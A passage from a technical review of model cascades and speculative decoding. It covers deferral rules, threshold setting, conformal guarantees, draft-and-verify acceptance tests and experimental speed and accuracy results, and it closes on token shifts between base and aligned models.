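Suppose the questions within each kind in the example are ordered randomly. The small model's score then has an AUROC of 0.86 for its own correctness, which would be excellent in practice, so Γ₁ = 0.74 × 0.26 × 0.364 = 0.070. But the same score has an AUROC of 0.90 for the large model's correctness, so Γ₂ = 0.812 × 0.188 × 0.396 = 0.060. The average gain over random deferral is therefore about 1 percentage point. If the large model had the same overall accuracy but made its errors evenly across the three kinds of question, Γ₂ would be zero and the gain would be 7 percentage points.

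Bouchard tested this by simulating scores that predicted the current model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9. One version depended only on whether that model was right. Another gave as much weight as possible to how many of the other seven models in the pool got the question wrong. The table compares these two versions at the first stage of cascades with up to three models. The "later answer" is the one the cascade would return after deferring.

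| Benchmark | AUROC for later answer: own correctness only | Gain over random | AUROC for later answer: shared difficulty | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.68 | 4.5 points | 0.89 | 1.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.79 | −1.8 |
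| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.64 | 5.3 | 0.89 | −0.1 |

The scores were equally good at finding the current model's mistakes, but on three benchmarks the second version did worse than deferring at random. The simulation uses one way of constructing scores and one pool of models, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to other settings. With real scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points. The gains were largest on SimpleQA, at 6.2 to 8.2 points depending on the score, and smaller on MATH, at 2.1 to 3.5. The scores used in the chosen cascades had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80, so a cascade can be worthwhile even with a mediocre score if the second model is right often enough where the first is wrong.

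*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated judges: JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label but writes no text, and GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive reasoning model. It sorted the test items by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. When all 13 were right, JEV and GPT-6 Astra both scored above 99%. When at least ten were wrong, both scored 9.6%, and many of those items had questionable labels. On items that three to nine of the other judges got wrong, JEV scored 13 to 15 points lower than GPT-6 Astra, so the stronger judge was mainly useful at middle difficulty.

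JEV's confidence identified much of that middle group. On the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV scored 94.7% and GPT-6 scored 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV scored 67.7% and GPT-6 scored 75.0%. This pattern did not hold when the judges had to check general responses for false claims without a reference text. JEV was right on 53.5% of these responses with an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence did not separate its errors from its correct verdicts. GPT-5.4, the strongest judge tested on that task, reached only 56%, so deferring to it would have gained little.

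### A case where every deferral hurt

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, from October 2026, provides a direct counter-example. It tested cascades of three low-cost judges on 1,646 texts, some of which contradicted themselves. The first judge, from Perplexity, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty texts and on sound ones) of 73.3%. It deferred its least confident cases to JEV, at 69.0%, which could defer some of them to GPT-6 Luna, at 67.0%. Every first-stage deferral rate tested, from 10% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points, lowered balanced accuracy. The researchers also chose the rates on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, 25 times over, and the best choice was always to defer nothing.

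The same study found a gain of 3.3 points on factual contradictions, where the first judge deferred 30% of its cases. The average quality of the confidence scores doesn't explain this, because the AUROC of confidence across the five low-cost judges was about 0.70 for both types of error. The judges that received the deferred cases did differ. On factual contradictions, the second judge was only about 1 point behind the first overall, but on self-contradictions it was 4 points behind. The judges also tended to miss the same texts on self-contradictions. Of all the errors made there by Perplexity's judge or another low-cost judge, 51% to 57% were made by both, a larger share than on any other type.

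This cascade ran its strongest model first, unlike a cost-saving cascade, so its confidence score has to meet a higher standard. It must pick out cases where the second model does better despite being weaker overall. The same standard applies when a large base model defers to a small guide in the alignment methods, although the guide has had a kind of training that the base model lacks.

### Setting the threshold

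If the second model's accuracy, a₂, is roughly constant, the expected-loss rule gives a threshold of a₂ − c. But operators rarely know a₂ for the inputs they will defer, and a chain of several models needs several thresholds that affect one another.

Call a query borderline if its score falls exactly on a threshold. Bouchard derives that, for the best set of thresholds, the average accuracy gained by deferring borderline queries, divided by the average added cost, must be the same at every threshold. In an invented example, deferring a borderline query from the first model to the second gains 0.10 correct answers on average and adds 2 units of cost, while deferring one from the second to the third gains 0.06 and adds 10. Keeping one query at the second model saves 10 units, enough to defer five more from the first. The cascade loses 0.06 correct answers and gains 0.50 at no extra cost, so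 the original thresholds were not the best. With two models there is only one threshold, and the condition reduces to the expected-loss rule for a borderline query. In all 20 of Bouchard's comparisons, a search guided by these ratios came within 0.12 points of the test accuracy of an exhaustive search.

Both searches need labelled examples, and a small sample can be misleading. Suppose an operator has 100 labelled items and wants a cascade that is as accurate as its stronger judge. At one threshold, the cascade is right and the stronger judge wrong on three items, and the reverse holds on three others. The estimated loss in accuracy is zero, but its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the cascade could plausibly be 4 points less accurate than the stronger judge.

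Li and colleagues therefore set the threshold using a lower confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic figure, instead of the estimate. With about 100 labels, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of work reduced the risk to under 1%. They then fixed the procedure and ran it on 570 new pairs of answers from two sources, on which JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it had to defer 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. In an earlier test, with easier pairs and a threshold fixed beforehand, it deferred 31% and cost 41% as much as GPT-6. The labelled sample protected accuracy in both tests, and the cost depended on how many pairs really needed GPT-6.

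### What a conformal guarantee covers

Using a lower confidence bound reduces the risk of choosing a bad threshold. Conformal prediction formally limits errors, and *Conformal Cascade* extends that limit to a chain of K models. Each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times with some randomness. An option's score is the share of runs that did not choose it, so options chosen more often have lower scores. If a model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, the scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B, and about 0.94 for C and D.

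The method sets the cut-off using n labelled questions. It sorts the scores of their correct answers from lowest to highest and, for an allowed miss rate α, takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 199 questions and α = 0.05, that is the 190th score. Every option that scores at or below the cut-off goes into the set. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves only A, so the cascade answers A, while a cut-off of 0.8 leaves A and B, so it defers. A smaller α raises the cut-off, which makes the sets larger and deferral more common.

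The proof assumes that the new question and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from one source. Each model's set then omits the correct answer with probability at most α. The cascade can accept a wrong answer from a given model only if that model's set omits the correct one, so with K models the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most Kα. For two models and α = 0.05, this bound is 10%, and the accepted set contains the right answer with probability at least 90%.

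The bound tightens to α if each model's sets still contain the right answer at the promised rate on the questions where the cascade stops at that model. This is a strong assumption, because the cascade stops early when a set has one option, and such a set is more likely to miss the right answer than a set with four. With α = 0.10 and a pair of Llama models, the measured miss rate was at most about 2 points above the 10% target on six of eight benchmarks. It was 12.4% and 13.0% on the other two, below the worst case of 20%. The researchers did not have the figures to check the assumption for each model separately.

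If the last model's set still has several options, the cascade returns the most frequent one, and the guaranteed limit on accepted errors doesn't cover that answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with up to ten options, the small Llama model's typical set contained all ten, and it accepted no answers. A set that contains every option always includes the correct one, so good coverage there isn't evidence that the model can answer the question. The limit is also an average over all questions, so errors can exceed it on a particular topic or for a particular group of users.

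The small model costs 1 per question and the large model 2.7, so the cascade costs less than the large model alone only if the small model accepts more than 37% of questions. On MMLU at α = 0.10, the small Llama model accepted 31%, so the cascade cost more than the large model (2.86 against 2.70), with an accuracy of 75.1% against 74.8%. Across four model families and 18 benchmarks, the conformal method was more accurate than the best ordinary threshold in 49 of 72 cases. But the researchers chose the settings for both methods using the test questions, so a user who had to choose them beforehand might see smaller gains.

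### Stopping before the answer is finished

All of these rules wait for the default model to finish. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, asks when a small model should stop partway through an answer and hand over. The answer takes T steps, each costing κ. A handover costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and the second model is right with probability q. Let b be the current estimate that the small model's finished answer would be right. After t steps, finishing has an expected cost of (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L, while handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is cheaper when

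b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last step the final term is zero, so this is the same as the expected-loss rule, where q is the second model's accuracy and γ/L is the penalty for calling it. At earlier steps the threshold is higher because finishing would still incur a penalty.

Shaikh learns the estimate b from earlier answers labelled right or wrong, rather than using a raw token probability. This involves measuring how often each level of a signal, such as token entropy, occurs in the two groups. Each new token then moves b up or down. The calculation treats the tokens' signals as independent given whether the answer will be right, which is only an approximation for real text.

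The formula does badly at the start of an answer. Shaikh simulated a small model that was right 60% of the time over 40 steps, with q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, L = 1 and κ = 0.002. The threshold was 0.828 at the first step, and the rule handed over 62% of queries immediately. The formula compares stopping now with finishing the whole answer, but leaves out the option of reading one more token, which takes 0.002 units of compute, and then deciding. A rule that includes this option works backwards from the last step, computing the best decision at each value of b. Its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer and rose to 0.75 at the last step. This rule handed over 40% of queries and reached 96.0% accuracy with 0.111 units of compute per query. The simpler formula reached 93.4% with 0.129 units, and a rule that always waited for the finished answer reached 95.9% with 0.140.

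These results come from a simulation in which the second model is equally accurate on every query. This assumption also makes Chow's rule optimal, and it rules out the problem of shared difficulty. Shaikh acknowledges that the assumption inflates the accuracy figures and says only the comparison between policies is meaningful. In a first test on real models, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model deferred to a 7-billion-parameter one. With the same amount of compute, stopping the smaller model early gave better results than letting it finish its answer before deferring. This experiment used a constant threshold, so it did not test the backward calculation.

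Shaikh also proves that, with the simple formula's threshold, errors in the estimate add at most L × E|b̂ − b| to the expected cost, where b̂ is the estimate used and b is the true probability given the same signals. The damage is greatest when the small model is confidently wrong. When the simulation gave 30% of the wrong answers the same signals as right ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the signals for those answers did not trigger a handover. Changing the threshold cannot separate these wrong answers from correct ones, since their signals are the same.

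## Deferring token by token, and doing it faster

A cascade can apply its deferral rule at every token instead of once per answer. In a token-level cascade, the small model computes its next-token distribution. If the highest probability passes the threshold, the cascade samples the token from that distribution. If not, it runs the large model on the text so far, takes one token from it and returns to the small model. A doubtful date in a 30-word translation then requires one call to the large model, and the small model's other words can stay.

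The alignment methods also switch models token by token, with the roles reversed. The experiments in this section, however, all tested ways to save time or money, mostly on translation, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. A few included chat or instruction-following tasks, and none measured safety.

### Why a token-level cascade is slow

A large language model usually spends more of its generation time reading from memory than calculating. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) notes that generating each token requires reading all of the model's weights, which can be about a terabyte. Modern chips can perform hundreds of operations for every byte they read, but generating text needs only a few, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle.

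A token-level cascade makes poor use of this spare capacity because the large model's weights must be read at every deferral to produce a single token. The large model must also process whatever the small model has written since the last deferral. Narasimhan and colleagues found this so slow that they let the small model write at most ten tokens before calling the large one.

Suppose the small model takes 2 milliseconds per token and the large one takes 50. A token-level cascade that defers on four of ten tokens takes 10 × 2 + 4 × 50 = 220 milliseconds, not counting the time the large model needs to catch up on the tokens it skipped. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts several tokens, say five, and the large model checks them all in one run that still takes about 50 milliseconds. If each check accepts four tokens and replaces the fifth, ten tokens take two rounds of 60 milliseconds,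 or 120 in total. Speculative decoding is faster here even though the large model checks every token.

### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, call the small model's distribution q and the large model's distribution p. One round of their method has four steps:

1. The drafter samples γ tokens one after another and keeps its distribution q for each position.
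2. The verifier runs once on the whole draft. Because the drafted tokens are already known, it can compute its distribution p at all γ positions in parallel, as well as at the position after the draft.
3. Starting from the left, the acceptance test keeps each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the method discards that token and everything after it. It samples a replacement from the residual distribution, which is max(0, p − q) rescaled to sum to 1. If it has accepted the whole draft, it samples one extra token from p.

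Each run of the verifier therefore adds at least one token and at most γ + 1.

For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The drafter gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the verifier gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Token | Drafter q | Verifier p | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added as replacement | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
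| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The drafter proposes B and C too often, so the test rejects some of them. It proposes A too rarely, so every replacement is an A. The final column equals the verifier's distribution.

The same argument works for any two distributions. A token x reaches the output as an accepted draft with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The test therefore rejects the draft with probability 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals Σ max(0, p − q). After a rejection, the replacement is drawn from the residual max(0, p − q) divided by this same sum, so the replacement step adds max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to the probability of x. The two parts sum to p(x). Since this is true at each position given the text before it, the whole output follows the verifier's distribution.

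The sum Σ max(0, p − q) is the total variation distance between the distributions, D(p, q). It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Here it is 0.2, so the test rejects one draft in five.

A simpler test would sample a token from each model and accept the draft only if the two samples matched. Leviathan and colleagues show why this is wasteful, using the example of two models that both choose uniformly among the same hundred options. Their samples would match only once in a hundred tries on average, while the ratio test would accept every draft because the two distributions are identical.

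With greedy decoding, the test accepts a drafted token only if it matches the verifier's top token, so the Aldrin draft fails at "Buzz". Under sampling, if the drafter gives "Buzz" a probability of 0.6 and the verifier gives it 0.3, the test accepts it half the time.

The guarantee holds for any drafter, so an aligned drafter cannot improve a base verifier's behaviour unless the acceptance test changes.

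### What the speed-up depends on

If every draft has the same chance a of passing, independently of the others, one verifier run yields on average

(1 − a^(γ+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is 3.69. To get the speed-up, one divides by 1 + γc, where c is the time of one drafter run relative to one verifier run.

A drafter that agrees with the verifier more often can still give a smaller speed-up. Leviathan and colleagues accelerated T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on English-to-German translation with greedy decoding. A 77-million-parameter drafter had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made generation 3.4 times faster. An 800-million-parameter drafter had an acceptance rate of 0.82 but made generation only 1.7 times faster, because it took longer to write each draft. When the models sampled at temperature 1, which leaves their probabilities unadjusted, the smaller drafter's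 acceptance rate fell to 0.62 and its speed-up to 2.6 times.

Speculative decoding saves time but requires more arithmetic, because the verifier also processes tokens that the test then rejects. With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, the verifier does 1.63 times as much arithmetic as in ordinary generation. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help where there is no spare computing capacity.

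The guarantee also depends on the software. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (2026) lists conditions for exactness when the drafter is not a model, including that the acceptance test must use the distribution the draft was sampled from and that each check must use fresh randomness. For example, if a program sharpens the drafter's probabilities before sampling but uses the original ones in the acceptance ratio, the output no longer exactly follows the verifier's distribution.

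### Loosening the check

Users would often accept a small departure from the verifier's distribution for more speed. Lossy speculative decoding accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/((1 − α)q(x))), where a larger α makes the test more lenient. In the three-token example with α = 0.3, the chance of accepting B rises from 0.67 to 0.95 and the chance of accepting C rises from 0.50 to 0.71, so the rejection rate falls from 20% to about 7%. With the usual residual distribution, the output probabilities become about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, which lie between the two models' probabilities.

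This kind of leniency moves the output towards the drafter regardless of how good the drafter is at that position. The Big Little Decoder (Kim et al., 2023) makes some use of confidence. Its small model generates tokens until its highest probability drops below a threshold, as in Chow's rule. The large model then checks the new tokens in parallel and goes back to the first position where the two models differ too much. In the greedy version, the difference is −log p(v), where v is the small model's top choice.

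Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the second step is still designed to stay close to the large model. Where the models differ a lot, the large model's prediction is always used, even if the small model's is right. But if the small model stays confident to the end, the large model may never check the answer.

### Speculative cascades

A cascade is meant to choose the better model at each position rather than imitate the larger one, so it needs a different standard. Narasimhan and colleagues replace the verifier's distribution p with a target distribution π, which can be any distribution computed from p and q. The test accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, π(x)/q(x)), and the residual becomes max(0, π − q), again rescaled. The proof of exactness is the same with π in place of p, so the output follows π.

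A deferral rule can be turned into a target π that equals q where the rule keeps the drafter and p where it defers. If the rule keeps the drafter, π(x)/q(x) is 1 for every token, and the test never rejects. If it defers, this is ordinary speculative decoding, with rejection rate D(p, q). Deferral therefore causes few rejections where the models nearly agree. In a sequential cascade, by contrast, every deferral requires a full run of the large model, even if that model would have chosen the same word.

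Parallel checking also makes it practical to compare the two models' confidence, because the large model has already scored every drafted position and the comparison adds almost no computation.

Narasimhan and colleagues concentrate on four rules. The table applies them to the three-token example with α = 0.3.

| Rule | When it defers | In the example | Target distribution | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
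| Chow | max q < 1 − α | 0.5 < 0.7, so it defers | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.20 |
| Diff | max q < max p − α | 0.5 is above 0.4, so it keeps the draft | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0 |
| OPT | max q < max p − α·D(p, q) | 0.5 < 0.64, so it defers | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.20 |
| Token-specific | p(v) < (1 − α) max p, for a drafted token v | 0.49 is the minimum, so only A passes | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.35 |

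Chow's rule uses only the drafter's confidence. Diff defers when the verifier's confidence exceeds the drafter's by more than α. OPT applies the expected-loss rule with a penalty of α·D(p, q) instead of a fixed penalty per call, because deferring here risks a rejection, which forces the system to throw away the rest of the draft. D(p, q) is the chance of that rejection. In the example, Diff requires a lead of 0.3, while OPT requires only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Since D(p, q) is never above 1, OPT defers whenever Diff does at the same α. An operator would tune α separately for each rule, so the example does not show which rule is best.

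OPT is named after the optimal rule, which compares the models' true expected losses. These losses are unknown in practice, so the formula estimates them from each model's highest probability. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that under 0-1 loss, using these estimates adds at most max |P − q| + max |P − p| to the combined loss and rejection cost, where P is the true distribution of the next token and each maximum is over tokens. The guarantee is therefore weak if either model's probabilities are far from the true ones. It also covers only one position at a time and doesn't account for how a choice affects later tokens.

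### Judging the token instead of the model

Chow, Diff and OPT have a weakness when the drafter samples. They use the drafter's highest probability, but the drafted token may not be the one with that probability. Suppose the drafter assigns its top token 0.80 and the verifier assigns its own top token 0.75. Diff and OPT then keep the drafter's distribution. One time in five, the drafter samples a token other than its top choice, and both rules accept it even if the verifier assigns it a very low probability.

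The token-specific rule approves a drafted token if the verifier gives it at least 1 − α times the probability of the verifier's most likely token. In the example, the cut-off is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the rule approves only A. Approved tokens keep the probability the drafter gave them. The drafter's remaining 0.5 is split among all three tokens in proportion to the verifier's probabilities. This adds 0.35 to A, for a total of 0.85, and leaves B with 0.10 and C with 0.05.

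That is higher than either model's probability for it, so the target distribution does not lie between the two models' distributions. The rule also rejects 35% of drafts here, compared with 20% in ordinary speculative decoding. In other cases it can reject fewer, because it always accepts an approved token, even if the drafter proposes that token much too often.

The rule is simpler with greedy decoding. If the large model gives "Edwin" a probability of 0.5 and "Buzz" 0.4, and α is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.35, so the system accepts "Buzz" and the draft continues. Leviathan and colleagues had already proposed this test as a lossy form of greedy decoding. Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to sampling and also tried two variants that subtract α instead of multiplying, one of which uses the drafter's probability for the drafted token. Results were mixed with T5 models, but the version in the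 table was usually best with the Gemma models they tested later.

### Results with T5

For the main speed test, Narasimhan and colleagues paired T5-small (77 million parameters) with T5-large (800 million). They fine-tuned both on English-to-German translation (WMT), very short news summaries (XSum) and longer news summaries (CNN/DM). The models sampled at temperature 1 and drafted five tokens at a time. The researchers timed 500 examples per task, one request at a time. They measured quality on the full validation sets by overlap with a reference text, using BLEU for translation and ROUGE-2 for summaries.

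The table shows how much faster each method was than the large model at the same quality. A number below 1 means the method was slower. The last column gives the best translation score each method reached without taking longer than the large model.

| Method | WMT | XSum | CNN/DM | Best BLEU on WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer cascade, Chow | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 16.56 |
| Token-level cascade, Chow | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 16.52 |
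| Lossy speculative decoding | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 17.26 |
| Big Little Decoder variant | 1.34 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 16.49 |
| Speculative cascade, Chow | 1.43 | 1.04 | 1.41 | 17.76 |
| Speculative cascade, Diff | 1.79 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 18.04 |
| Speculative cascade, OPT | 1.95 | 1.17 | 1.80 | 18.33 |
| Speculative cascade, token-specific | 1.85 | 1.18 | 1.89 | 22.50 |

Running Chow's rule speculatively raised its speed-up on translation from 1.03 to 1.43, but its speed-ups were still below those of lossy speculative decoding on all three tasks. Rules that also use the large model's probabilities gained more. One of them, OPT, reached 1.95 on translation, though no method exceeded 1.18 on XSum. With T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, as the verifier, OPT's speed-up on translation rose to 2.61. The ordinary whole-answer cascade reached 2.46 on translation but was slower than T5-XL alone on both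 summary tasks.

Sequential cascades had an advantage at the fast, low-quality end of the range because they can skip the large model entirely when the small one is confident, whereas a speculative cascade runs the large model after every draft. Narasimhan and colleagues list the resulting increase in total computation among the limitations of their method.

The token-specific rule's BLEU score of 22.50 is far above the others, but much of that gain seems to come from avoiding unlikely words. At temperature 1, both models sample such words fairly often, and the token-specific target makes them rarer. The same paper also reports results with top-P sampling, which keeps only enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of P. At P = 0.8, the token-specific rule scored 25.64 on translation and lossy speculative decoding scored 23.98. At P = 0.1, where few unlikely words remain,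 the scores were 27.49 and 27.35.

The token-specific rule was still faster at P = 0.1, with a speed-up of 1.74 against 1.55. Changing α has hardly any effect on lossy decoding in this setting, because truncation gives most tokens a verifier probability of zero, and dividing zero by 1 − α still gives zero. In one test, a fine sweep over α gave only three distinct combinations of speed and quality. The speculative cascade avoids this problem by applying its rule to the original distributions and then mixing the truncated ones.

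### Why a cascade can beat its larger model

Exact speculative decoding can only match the verifier, whereas a cascade can gain from the positions where the small model is better. Narasimhan and colleagues estimated the possible gain by running both T5 models at every token and applying Diff, ignoring the extra computation. On translation and XSum, the combination often scored higher than the large model alone. Even Chow's rule did so over a small range of thresholds. They cite Kim and colleagues, who explain the gain by comparing the combination to an ensemble, in which several models together make fewer errors than any one of them. Where both models are poor, a cascade can also accept the small model's token despite their disagreement, which avoids pointless rejections.

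### Results with Gemma

Narasimhan and colleagues then tested Gemma 2 models on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, with a 2-billion-parameter model drafting for a 27-billion-parameter one. On every benchmark except TriviaQA, the token-specific rule needed fewer rejections than the other methods to match the large model's quality, and it reached the highest quality overall, often above the large model's. The results were similar with a 9-billion-parameter verifier.

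These results count rejections. They cannot show how much time the method would save, because the drafter proposed only one token at a time and the verifier ran at every position. Fewer rejections should allow faster generation with longer drafts, but the speed measurements come only from T5.

The OPT rule did less well with the Gemma models than with T5. The researchers suggest that the highest probability was a good sign of accuracy in both T5 models after fine-tuning. The two Gemma models differ much more in size, and the researchers expect the larger one's probabilities to be closer to the truth. If so, OPT gives the smaller model too much weight by comparing the models' highest probabilities. The token-specific rule instead uses the large model's probabilities to judge both the drafted token and the alternative.

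A small aligned model and a large base model may be even less comparable, since they differ in training as well as size. The Gemma experiments did not test this, because most paired two instruction-tuned models and an additional programming test paired two models that had only been pre-trained. The T5 and Gemma experiments measured text overlap, correct answers and programs that passed their tests, but not safety or which replies people preferred.

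### When faster checking produces longer answers

Narasimhan and colleagues kept the outputs in these experiments short, capping translations at 80 tokens, summaries at 128 or fewer, and mathematics and code at 320. Models that reason at length before answering can write thousands of tokens. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested OPT, the token-specific rule and three other lenient rules with such models. They compared each rule with exact speculative decoding on the same prompts, using twelve drafter–verifier pairs on six benchmarks at temperature 1.

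They found that lenient checking often made the texts longer. At their most lenient settings, the five rules accepted on average 1.34 times as many tokens per verifier run, but the texts were 1.54 times as long. Tokens per second can therefore rise while the user waits longer for the answer. The longer wait shows up in the number of verifier runs needed to finish a text. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, relative to exact speculative decoding.

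| Drafter and verifier | OPT: length | OPT: verifier runs | Token-specific: length | Token-specific: verifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.99 | 1.34 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| EAGLE-3 head, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
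| All twelve pairs | 1.55 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The first two pairs combine a small and a large model from the same developer, and both rules reduced the number of runs. In the third pair, the drafter is an ordinary Llama model and the verifier is a Llama model with extra training in long reasoning. With this pair, OPT made the answers twice as long and needed a third more runs. An EAGLE-3 head is a small add-on that drafts from the verifier's internal representations and can't write text by itself. With the EAGLE-3 pair, the software's change for the token-specific rule affected only the acceptance test, not the residual.

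Across all twelve pairs, OPT lost an average of 14 percentage points of accuracy on the graded tasks, and the token-specific rule lost half a point. Wang and colleagues also had a language model score replies to open-ended chat prompts out of 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, OPT scored 5.74 and the token-specific rule 7.49. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 3.95 and 7.21. These are the only chat scores in this group of experiments, and they are based on 80 prompts, one judge and only the first reply in each conversation.

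Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran out of space. When the researchers forced lenient runs that were still reasoning near the length limit to stop and answer, correct answers rose from 126 to 439 out of 1,132. The kinds of tokens the rules accepted may explain the rest. In a sample of traced runs, the rules accepted some tokens that exact checking would have rejected. The verifier typically gave these tokens probabilities of 0.01 to 0.09 under OPT and the three other rules, compared with 0.29 under the token-specific rule, where they were usually its first or second choice. This agrees with the earlier criticism that OPT can approve the drafter's whole distribution because of one high probability. But Wang and colleagues don't know why an unlikely word makes a model reason for longer. They also used their own versions of the rules, and milder settings lengthened the texts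 less.

### Skipping the check

A speculative cascade still runs the large model on every draft, but some newer systems try to avoid that. *From Positionwise Confidence to Prefix Scheduling* (2026) uses only information from the drafter to decide whether to call the large model to verify each block of tokens. If it skips the call, it also decides how much of the block to keep, and the drafter continues from there. Like a sequential cascade, this method can avoid running the large model, but a confident error by the drafter may then go into the text unchecked.

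*RLM-Cascade* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) checks complete replies instead of individual tokens, because token-level checking requires both models' probabilities and a shared vocabulary, which companies that sell access to their models seldom provide together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a reply, and Claude Opus 4.8 either approves it or writes a better one. Approval takes about five tokens and costs around a fifth of a direct Opus reply, while a rewrite costs about 15% more than a direct reply. Simple keyword rules send easy requests to DeepSeek alone, at about 2% of the price.

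Over 125 requests from programming sessions, the system cost 45.8% less than using Opus directly. On a separate set of 20 tasks, it passed all 20 and Opus passed 19, a difference too small to mean much. The median reply took 2.0 seconds instead of 3.7, though the first word took about twice as long to appear. Most of the savings came from the keyword rules. In a log of 39 requests, they sent 64% to DeepSeek without any check by Opus. Opus approved the replies to another 10% and rewrote the replies to the remaining 26%. Opus approves replies by written judgement rather than by a ratio of probabilities, so even the replies it checks aren't guaranteed to follow its distribution.

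## Where base and aligned models choose different words

A base model's confidence can guide alignment only if it tends to be low at the words an aligned model would change. This is plausible because many things can follow a question in ordinary text, such as an answer, a second question, a joke or a complaint. A base model spreads its probability over all of them, while alignment training favours the helpful reply. Once that reply is under way, its facts depend little on who is writing, so both models should give the same words high probability.

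Most of this evidence concerns style, instruction-following and mathematical reasoning. The words that alignment changes include those in refusals and safety warnings, but the figures on base-model confidence do not separate these from other words.

### Ranking the aligned model's words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured what they call token distribution shift. The aligned model answers a question by greedy decoding. At each position, the base model receives the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and computes a next-token distribution. The researchers call the position unshifted if the aligned model's token ranks first in that distribution, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

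Suppose an aligned model answers "Who is Buzz Aldrin?" with "Great question! Buzz Aldrin is an American former astronaut." The table shows invented results for some of the tokens.

| Aligned model's token | Base model's top token and its probability | Rank of the aligned model's token | Kind of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | Buzz, 0.30 | 25 | Shifted |
| question | question, 0.75 | 1 | Unshifted |
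| Buzz | Buzz, 0.60 | 1 | Unshifted |
| Aldrin | Aldrin, 0.97 | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | was, 0.45 | 2 | Marginal |

Across 1,000 test prompts, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and about 8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues also compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one aligned with RLHF and two with instruction tuning alone, and found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted.

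The tokens that shifted most often were stylistic. Some open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Of course"), and others start a list ("Here are some", "1.") or a closing reminder ("Remember"). Still others appear in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "cannot", "However" and the first part of "apologize". Names, numbers and other factual content mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one example about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the answer, "Chihuahua", and the animal's weight and length.

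The base and aligned models differed less as a reply went on. Within about five tokens, the aligned model's choice ranked better than fifth on average when the base model's options were ordered by probability. Near the end of a reply, the base model gave that choice a probability close to 1.

A small share of shifted tokens can make a large difference to behaviour. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot", a base model can predict much of the rest, because its training text contains plenty of refusals. A refusal may therefore contain two or three shifted tokens and fifty unshifted ones, even though the base model would have answered the question if it had written the first word itself.

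### Does low confidence find these positions?

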